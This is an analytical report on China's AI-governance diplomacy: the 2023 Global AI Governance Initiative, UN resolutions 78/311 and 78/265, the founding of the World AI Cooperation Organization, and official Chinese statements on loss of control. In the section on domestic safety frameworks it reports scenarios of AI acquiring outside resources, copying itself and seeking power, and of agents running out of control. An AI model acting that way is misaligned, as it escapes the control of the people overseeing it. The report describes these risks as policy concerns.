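# China's proposals for UN-centered AI governance and the World AI Cooperation Organization

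## The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 General Assembly resolution

Since October 2023, the Chinese government has argued that countries should work out the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) together at the United Nations. That month, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a statement of principles. In July 2024, China secured the adoption of Resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries with AI, in the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states. It later founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

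Other governments and AI researchers want to know what these proposals mean for the most powerful AI. This includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of intellectual work; and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. China might want the UN to address these dangers separately, or it might see them as one concern among several, alongside development, sovereignty and general security. Telling which is the case first requires knowing what procedures the UN uses to treat an issue separately.

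### How a subject reaches the General Assembly

An agenda item is a numbered subject heading under which the UN General Assembly debates, circulates documents and adopts resolutions. Any member state can propose one. Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, the Secretary-General sends out a provisional agenda at least 60 days before the regular session opens in September, which must include every item proposed by a member. A government that misses that date can request a supplementary item up to 30 days before the opening. After that, an item can be added only if it is "of an important and urgent character" and a majority of the members present and voting agree. Every proposal needs an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, background documents or a draft resolution.

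The proposals then go to the General Committee, which consists of the Assembly's President, its 21 Vice-Presidents and the chairs of its six Main Committees. The committee recommends whether to include an item on the agenda, reject it or postpone it to a later session, but the Assembly makes the final decision. The committee may discuss an item's substance only where that bears on its recommendation. Five of the vice-presidencies go to the permanent members of the Security Council, so China has a seat on this committee too.

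A special session is a meeting of the Assembly outside its regular sessions, on one subject. The Assembly can fix a date for one itself, and the Security Council or a majority of members can request one. A single government can also request one, in which case the Secretary-General asks the other members whether they concur. If a majority (97 of the 193 members) concurs within 30 days, the session must open within another 15 days. The provisional agenda contains only the items in the original request, and adding more requires a two-thirds majority.

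A non-binding resolution is a recommendation, so a government that ignores it breaks no law, though it may face political consequences. The Assembly can also use such a resolution to assign work to UN staff, such as writing a report. The Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote because no delegation requests one, but some delegations may still dislike parts of the text.

So AGI could receive separate treatment at the UN in three degrees, from the strongest to the weakest:

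1. Its own agenda item or special session.
2. Its own body or instrument, such as an agency, an expert panel or a treaty.
3. Its own passage in a wider text, such as a paragraph on frontier AI or loss of control in a resolution about AI in general.

In August 2025 the Assembly established the Scientific Panel, a group of 40 independent experts. The United Nations describes their mandate as reporting each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This covers AI as a whole, so the panel can write about AGI but is not dedicated to it.

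### The Initiative, clause by clause

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, presents it as part of a set of Chinese foreign-policy programmes on development, security and civilization. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals.

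The 2023 Initiative opens with its broadest language. It says that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", that its governance "bears on the future of humanity", and that countries should put equal emphasis on development and security. This language could apply equally to AGI and to deepfakes.

Under the second proposal, anyone who supplies AI products and services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The danger here is the misuse of AI by a foreign government or company. The third proposal also concerns misuse, by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organized criminal groups. It adds that all countries, especially major ones, should be prudent in developing and using military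 AI.

The Initiative next says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and it opposes disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In Chinese diplomacy the last phrase means sanctions and export controls that a state imposes without UN authority. The text names no country, but most readers probably took it to mean the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. An equal right to develop AI would also be hard to reconcile with any scheme that let only a few states, or none, build the most dangerous systems, and the Initiative does not address this difficulty.

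The fifth proposal matters most for frontier AI. China wants a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter or lighter management depending on the level and category. The text does not define the levels or name anyone to do the testing. Under the same proposal, organizations that research and develop AI should make it more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This last requirement is the closest the Initiative comes to addressing loss of control, and it is a real commitment in principle. But it takes up half a sentence in a list of good engineering practices, applies equally to spam filters and frontier models, and gives nobody a stated duty to act if control fails. It falls short of even the third degree, which requires a passage devoted to the subject.

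Proposals six to ten cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review, decision-making by consensus and the use of AI to govern AI. The eleventh calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, then states China's support for "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The wording is cautious, since China supports only discussions, and only the discussions are placed within the UN framework. This leaves open whether the institution itself would be a UN organ, so it could be a body like WAICO. The institution would coordinate on major issues of "international AI development, security, and governance" together. AI would then have its own body, which is the second degree, but AGI would be at most part of that body's work.

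The Initiative does not use the terms AGI, frontier AI, superintelligence or loss of control. This omission does not amount to a refusal to discuss them, and Chinese officials later warned explicitly of loss of control.

China also brought the text to the UN. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked for its circulation as an Assembly document, which became A/78/565. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, chose five existing agenda items:

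| Item | Subject | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Information and communications technologies for sustainable development | Development |
| 19 (a) | Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development, under globalization and interdependence | Development |
| 94 | Information and telecommunications in the context of international security | Security |
| 106 | The convention that bans biological and toxin weapons | Biological weapons |
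| 108 | Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes | Crime |

China filed the Initiative as more than a development paper, since three of the five headings lie outside development. The crime heading matches the Initiative's clause on criminal groups. The reason for the biological weapons heading is less clear, because the Initiative's only reference to biology is a mention of biodiversity. The diplomats may have been thinking of terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, but the letter gives no reasons. None of the five headings mentions AI, and Zhang did not ask for a new heading on it.

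### Resolution 78/311

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is much narrower than the Initiative. It addresses one of the Initiative's concerns, the gap between rich and poor countries. Capacity-building means helping a country get the skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions it needs to build, use and govern AI.

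The Assembly handled the resolution under item 13, which covers follow-up to major UN conferences and summits "in the economic, social and related fields", so this time China worked only under a development heading. The draft of 25 June 2024, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), listed 28 sponsors, half of them African and none Western. The text went straight to the full Assembly, which adopted it without a vote on 1 July. By then it had more than 140 sponsors. Foreign Minister Wang Yi put the number at 143 in a speech at the UN that September, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024).

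The resolution's preamble limits the subject to "the non-military domain". It describes the risks in general terms, stating that improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Assembly calls poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development.

In the first of fifteen operative paragraphs, the Assembly resolves to bridge the digital divides between and within countries, with the aim of using AI's benefits, "minimizing its risks" and speeding up progress on the UN's development goals. Paragraphs 2 to 5 cover funding, connectivity, training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard formula that obliges no one to transfer anything. In paragraph 6 the Assembly asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".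 Paragraphs 7 and 8 cover open-source AI, linguistic diversity, algorithmic bias and the barriers that women, people with disabilities and other groups face. The remaining paragraphs mostly concern work for institutions, including UN agencies and development banks.

In paragraph 12, the Assembly supports the UN in playing a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", but the paragraph does not mention AI governance. Fu Cong, Zhang's successor as ambassador, spoke to reporters on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. According to Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Fu said that China had also wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. The Assembly did not adopt that position in this resolution.

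The resolution does not mention AGI, frontier AI, superintelligence or loss of control. It also omits the Initiative's reference to human control and its proposal for testing by risk level. More surprisingly, it does not use the word "sovereignty", even though the Initiative devotes a separate proposal to sovereignty. The nearest equivalents are references to each country's "national needs, policies and priorities" and to the UN Charter. The resolution also drops the phrase "unilateral coercive measures". Instead, the Assembly notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter could hinder AI development, which looks like the same complaint in words the United States could accept.

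Some commentary overstates the resolution's safety content. The resolution does not call for robust frameworks against misuse and cyberattacks, although Correa (2024) claims it does in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*. The word "safe" occurs often in the resolution, but nearly always in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which comes from an American text.

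### The American counterpart

That text is Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. Both resolutions came up under agenda item 13, leave out military AI, and open their operative part with a promise to bridge the digital divides.

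The American text covers safety in more detail. The Assembly encourages states to identify, test and reduce risks before systems are deployed, to let users and outsiders report faults and incidents, and to promote human oversight. It also asks those who build and use AI to share information about risks, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems", which is the closest either resolution comes to frontier AI. None of these provisions deals specifically with AGI. The oversight is mainly the review of automated decisions about people, such as a refused benefit claim, and advanced systems are mentioned only in passing.

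According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American ambassador introduced the draft by noting the "many existential challenges" of AI and urging countries to govern the technology "rather than have it govern us". The resolution itself contains nothing so stark. China's silence on AGI in July 2024 was therefore ordinary for the Assembly at that time, and is weak evidence that China was especially reluctant to raise the subject.

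Perhaps unexpectedly, the US-led resolution comes closer to recognizing a UN role in AI governance than anything in China's paragraph 12. In it, the Assembly acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The United States supported the Chinese resolution. Lederer reported that Fu thanked the Americans for their "positive role" and called the two texts complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. He also attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed in June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, which he thought hard to reconcile with an inclusive business environment. He said China broadly supported other countries' idea of a separate Assembly resolution on military AI. China was thus willing to see one part of the AI problem get its own text, though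 that part was military AI rather than AGI.

Such agreement has since become harder to reach. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft came from Russia, not China. It backs the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN's meeting of governments on AI governance, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

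### What followed at the UN

Within two months of the resolution, China and the UN Secretariat held a workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai, and nearly 40 countries took part. In September 2024, at a meeting in New York that China and Zambia had initiated, Wang announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan and proposed a "group of friends", an informal caucus of supportive states, to help carry it out.

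Backer (2025), in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, reproduces the full plan. It sets out five goals and ten actions for China, intended mainly to benefit the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific taken as a political group. Most of the actions are practical: joint laboratories, language data, and ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The plan again invokes sovereignty, this time as "sovereign equality". The fifth goal, on safety, goes beyond Resolution 78/311. China supports global frameworks for assessing AI risk "under the framework of the U.N.", as well as joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. These assessments could cover frontier AI, though the plan does not mention it. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote approvingly of the arrangement in the AI Ethics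 and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), which describes safety and governance as "vital components" of capacity-building.

Wang also gave a reason for keeping the parts together. He said that AI governance covers ethics, safety, standards, capacity-building and institutions, and that "a biased or selective approach is neither advisable nor feasible". He called for a governance mechanism within the UN framework in which all countries take part, a firmer request than the Initiative's support for discussions. Wang did not mention AGI, so he was not rejecting a separate process for it, but a government that holds to this principle will find it easier to argue for one broad mechanism than for a separate one for AGI.

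The resolution set one task with a deadline. In paragraph 15, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report to its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, with recommendations. The Secretary-General's report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building is a separate document. It went to the seventy-ninth session, and the United Nations traces it to a request in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024.

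The most concrete result so far is a network of training and research centres, for which China shares the credit. A UN speaker told the same New York meeting that the UN's advisory body had recommended such a network in September 2024. Saudi Arabia and Kenya then rallied governments behind the idea, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Nineteen countries and organizations signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and helped coordinate the launch, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The centre had spent the previous year training officials and researchers from the Global South in AI ethics, "security governance" and international cooperation. The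 network plans training programmes, open computing infrastructure and knowledge sharing.

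## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to signed agreement

Eleven days after that network launched in Geneva, ministers and envoys from 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the agreement that creates WAICO. Li Qiang, China's premier, had proposed a world organization for AI cooperation about a year earlier, on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference, an annual gathering of officials, researchers and companies in Shanghai.

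Li gave two main reasons for a new organization. The first was that global governance was fragmented because countries differed widely in their rules and their ideas about regulation, and Li wanted a framework with broad support soon. The second was the fear that AI would become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Li complained of scarce chips and limits on the exchange of talent, and said China would share its experience and products, above all with the Global South. Li also mentioned the risks of AI and the need to balance development with security, but the argument was mostly about access and coordination.

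Chinese state media still make this case. The *Economic Daily* (2026), a state newspaper, complained in November that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented, and gives developing countries far too little say. The last complaint is easy to support, since the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote several of the best-known AI principles. WAICO is a less convincing remedy for fragmentation, because until many more countries join, it is one more forum among several.

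Xi presented the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, and said he hoped the organization would help make AI a public good for the world. The United States, Japan and Canada, all APEC members, have not joined WAICO. By mid-June 2026, when Chinese officials presented a white paper on global governance, the government was stepping up its preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join before the signing.

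Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, Kazakhstan its minister for AI, and Russia a deputy head of the presidential staff. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The next day, Xi announced the new organization at the opening of the 2026 conference as a Chinese answer to "the call of the Global South". *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents it as the first such body. That description is fair for a treaty-based organization devoted only to AI. The Global Partnership on AI, which a mostly Western group of governments launched in 2020, is a looser arrangement.

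### Members and legal status

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China apparently brings the total to 29. Eight more countries signed within weeks, making 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November the Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38, the latest count.

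No G7 government has signed. Attendance at the conference was much broader than membership. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives. Still, the members include China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia, which are among the ten most populous countries. The absences matter more for frontier AI, because China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. If WAICO ever adopted strict safety rules for such models, the rules would not apply to the American companies that build the most capable ones.

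Signing a treaty like this usually signals an intention to join, and each country must then ratify or accept the text under its own law. China went first, with its legislature voting to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks later, Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China's government, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site. The notification suggests that China is the depositary, the state that keeps a treaty's official records.

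Treaties that found an organization normally take effect once an agreed number of countries have ratified them. The Chinese and Russian announcements do not give such a number, report that the agreement has entered into force, or name a secretary-general or other head. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, welcomed the ratification on 9 November but described making the organization operational as work ahead, according to Xinhua. At that point, WAICO probably had little more than a treaty, a host city and a list of founding members.

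### What the agreement provides

The full text of the agreement is hard to find. The Chinese legislature's decision approves it in a single sentence without describing its terms, so the most authoritative description is the one-paragraph summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. According to the ministry, WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

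A slightly fuller account comes from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, six of them from WAICO's founding members. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three objectives: wider cooperation in line with the UN Charter, more access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. Sostav (2026), a Russian trade publication, gave much the same aims when it reported Russia's acceptance. RCC also lists the main functions:

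- harmonizing technical standards, so that countries judge AI products by similar specifications;
- making AI systems from different suppliers work together;
- supporting open-source AI, meaning models and code that anyone can download and adapt.

This list of functions is second-hand, and the agreement may contain more. The list describes an organization for trade, technology and development, with safety as a general aim.

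Both accounts omit most of the details that would show how strong WAICO is. Neither specifies its organs, whether each member has one vote, on what terms new countries can join or who pays, though a host country often covers much of the early cost. Neither mentions any powers over safety, such as inspecting laboratories, licensing large models, collecting accident reports or ordering a developer to stop. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send inspectors to check nuclear material in countries that have signed safeguards agreements with it. The WAICO agreement might settle some of these points, so their absence from two short summaries is not evidence that members decided against such powers.

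Neither summary mentions frontier AI, AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, so the same caution applies here. The aim of safe development is broad enough that members could later start a programme on any of these, if the rules allow it. Common technical standards might be the most natural place to begin, because a standard can specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Support for open-source AI could have the opposite effect. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. Kendra Schaefer, director of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, that open release becomes riskier as models become more powerful. She read Xi's speech as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source despite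 safety concerns. An organization with a mandate to spread open models would eventually have to decide whether some are too dangerous to spread. It is unclear from the summaries who would make that decision.

### The Shanghai pledges and the reasons for joining

China also offered practical help in Shanghai. According to Caixin Global, Xi made three pledges:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years;
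- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional or political blocs: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS;
- the use of Mazu, a Chinese AI system for early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

These are promises by China, so they do not depend on WAICO having a budget or staff. They are also fairly modest. Five thousand places over five years works out to seven or eight a year for each of the roughly 130 countries in the G77, the main bloc of developing states at the UN. That could still matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists. None of the three pledges is aimed at the dangers of AI, although the training could cover them, as the Fudan centre's courses on "security governance" already do to some extent.

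Guo gave a similar account of WAICO's priorities in November, saying China would focus the organization on practical cooperation with the Global South and on capacity-building, so that all countries share in the opportunities and gains from AI. These priorities closely match Resolution 78/311 and suggest that WAICO will take up the development half of the Initiative well before the safety half.

The leaders who came to Shanghai mostly made similar requests. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and saw a chance to get past zero-sum competition. He also asked for Kazakhstan to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and to build a "digital bridge" with China.

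Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for practical results, including better access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Thailand's Anutin Charnvirakul talked about fraud, scams and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. The signing announcements do not name Cambodia or Thailand among the members, so these remarks are better evidence of what attracts governments to China's programme than of why members signed the agreement.

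An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web, which drew on Reuters reporting, gave a broader reason. China has gained ground in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks such offers probably matter more in countries without frontier AI companies, which is most of the world. This seems right, and it helps explain why what is known of WAICO includes so little about frontier risk, since a government that cannot get enough chips to run a model is unlikely to put controlling superintelligence first.

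### Supplement or rival to the UN

WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global also describes it. The Initiative's cautious wording on an international institution allowed for this, but WAICO departs from what China had led people to expect. Li proposed it at a Chinese conference, governments signed the agreement in a Chinese city, and the official announcements mention no negotiation in a UN forum. WAICO differs even more from the UN mechanism Wang asked for in 2024.

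The reference to the UN Charter does little to establish an institutional link between WAICO and the UN. Many organizations affirm the Charter's purposes, including NATO in the first line of its founding treaty. UN specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization have their own treaties, members and budgets, but each also has a formal agreement that ties it to the UN. The IAEA is independent too, but it reports to the General Assembly every year. WAICO could conclude a similar agreement, which would be a good test of China's intentions, but the announcements so far do not mention one.

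Chinese officials reply that WAICO supplements the UN and does not compete with it. They have some support from Guterres, who called the organization a "natural development" and attended the signing. China has also kept using UN channels, which suggests it has not given up on the UN. In November 2025, four months after Li's speech, the government submitted the Initiative to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

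Guterres's approval should not count for too much, since a Secretary-General has good reason to stay on good terms with a permanent member of the Security Council. His requests in Shanghai are more informative. Caixin Global reports that he called for affordable computing, wider training and mutually recognized standards for model testing, risk identification and liability, all grounded in international law. He said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, and noted that more than 20 countries had joined the UN's own capacity-building network. The UN and WAICO are therefore both about to offer developing countries training and other help with AI. If the two coordinate, "supplement" will be a fair description, but otherwise they will compete for the same ministers' time and donors' money.

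Critics worry more about rivalry with the West. Schaefer sees WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, and as a deliberate counterweight to bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She also expects it to steer developing countries towards Chinese chips, models and software. In her view, Xi is betting that a Shanghai-based alternative will attract governments that cannot afford the leading American models and resent following rules they had no part in writing. She thinks this offer is better than most of China's earlier ones, but notes that China has a poor record in founding technology-governance organizations, and wants a broader range of countries to sign before she concludes that WAICO is making progress.

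The nine later members only partly satisfy her. Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia add some variety, but Iran and Sudan do not make the group look less like a circle of states at odds with Washington. The camps are also less clearly divided than "counterweight" implies, because Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI as well.

Costigan doubts China's sincerity. China promises to respect every country's sovereignty and culture in AI, but she sees nothing in the documents released around the conference to convince anyone that it would put those promises above its own political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model from its own government's data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Taiwan is an unusually hard case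 because Beijing does not accept that it is a country, so the example is weaker evidence of how China would treat Kenya or Peru. Costigan adds that China's claim to be a developing country becomes harder to sustain as its economic power grows.

On 24 September 2025, before WAICO existed, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, a week before the signing in Shanghai, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

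Kratsios was speaking of international bodies in general, so his objection applies to the UN at least as much as to WAICO. By then the United States was also unwilling to join a strong UN body, which weakens the charge that China split a consensus by going outside the UN and gives China a practical excuse for starting with willing countries. But the objection hardly fits WAICO as the summaries describe it, since harmonizing standards and supporting open-source software involve little central control. It would apply fully to a UN agency that could license or halt AGI development, though neither the Initiative nor the published summaries of WAICO's agreement propose one.

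## What Chinese officials say about loss of control and superintelligence

The published summaries of the WAICO agreement do not mention loss of control, and the texts that China took to the UN in 2023 and 2024 barely address it. Chinese officials have written and spoken about it more openly elsewhere. Their texts can be compared by whether they name the risk, where they place it, and what they propose the UN do about it.

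### The 2025 Action Plan

On 26 July 2025, the day Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the Shanghai conference also released a thirteen-point plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). The plan opens by referring to AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" and includes controllability among its principles. It does not mention loss of control, AGI or superintelligence, and it even omits the Initiative's clause on keeping AI under human control.

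The Global AI Governance Action Plan covers safety in its tenth point, after points on data supply, energy use and AI in public services. It calls on governments to study risks promptly, sort AI systems by type and level of risk, test them, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and support research into making AI interpretable. Most of this would help with a model that had escaped its developers' control, but it would help just as much with fraud or a data leak. The plan does not give the UN any of these tasks. It suggests an "open platform" for sharing good practice but does not say who would host it.

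The eleventh point describes the UN as the "main channel" for helping developing countries bridge the digital divide. The plan also supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls for discussions on global AI governance that promote "safe, equitable and inclusive development". Either body could take up loss of control under that wording, though the plan does not call for this. It explicitly calls for capacity-building to have "a prominent position on the global AI governance agenda", but does not request similar prominence for any risk.

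### Xi's speech in Shanghai

A year later, Xi (2026) gave risk a higher place, making it the second of four "observations" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, after innovation and before exchange between civilizations and global governance. He called for attention to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), an official Chinese pairing. Inherent risks arise within the technology, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend, while secondary risks come from its use, such as AI-assisted fraud. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

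Xi used the phrase "loss of control" only near the end of the speech, when he said that countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not describe the measures or explain what would count as a loss of control. A Xinhua commentary issued the same day matched the four observations to China's four global initiatives, on development, security, civilization and governance. The commentator repeated the pairing of inherent and secondary risks but left out loss of control, so state media probably cared more about spreading other parts of the speech.

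In the same paragraph as the risks, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials usually make this complaint about American export controls. Like the Initiative's equal right to develop AI, it is hard to reconcile with strict limits on dangerous systems, since any government subject to such limits could make the same objection. Xi gave no way to tell a reasonable precaution from a pretext. Chinese officials themselves treat foreign AI as a security threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

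Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations" and agree soon on a global governance framework, but he did not ask the UN or WAICO to work on loss of control.

Specialists disagree somewhat about how much the speech changed. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. "Controllability" is an old theme in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people intend. The word "inherent" is one hint that Xi might. But an essay in the Communist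 Party's top theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power as AI spreads. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) takes a more political view and ties China's AI race to the need to preserve the Party's control.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on where Xi raised the risks in his speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it as a formality. This time Xi placed it prominently, days after giving it more attention than usual at a national science conference, and Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Lu's explanation is that Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which makes the danger less remote and gives Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

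The texts have given safety and risk more prominence over time, which supports Lu. The Initiative mentioned human control only in passing, as a requirement. Safety was tenth of thirteen points in 2025, and risk was second of four in 2026. This does not settle Arcesati's doubt, because officials can raise a topic earlier in a speech without being any clearer about it.

### The domestic safety frameworks

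The term was new for Xi, but Chinese regulators had been using it for two years. In September 2024, a safety framework appeared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. The framework also supports an international AI institution within the UN framework, in much the same words as the Initiative.

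The regulator's second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before seeking resources and power. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

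AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI policy, told the Shanghai news site The Paper that the framework clearly identifies the risks of loss of control and malicious use (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. This probably refers to AI speeding up its own development.

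These frameworks are good evidence that Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously, but they are domestic documents that bind no other government and make no proposal to the General Assembly. Regulators have also begun to write narrower rules. In May 2026 they issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. This is a more everyday danger than the 2024 scenario, since it includes cases such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

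Beijing takes the risk seriously, but that has not made it friendlier to Western calls for a slowdown. When American AI companies and researchers raised the alarm in September 2026, China dismissed some of their warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke reports in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. She also thinks Beijing has a more immediate fear, that people will use AI to tear society apart.

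Publishing a warning about loss of control is compatible with rejecting a rival's remedy for it in the same month. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. A government with that view has good reason to invest in testing and emergency plans, and less reason to ask for an emergency meeting of the world's governments.

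### The *Qiushi* essay

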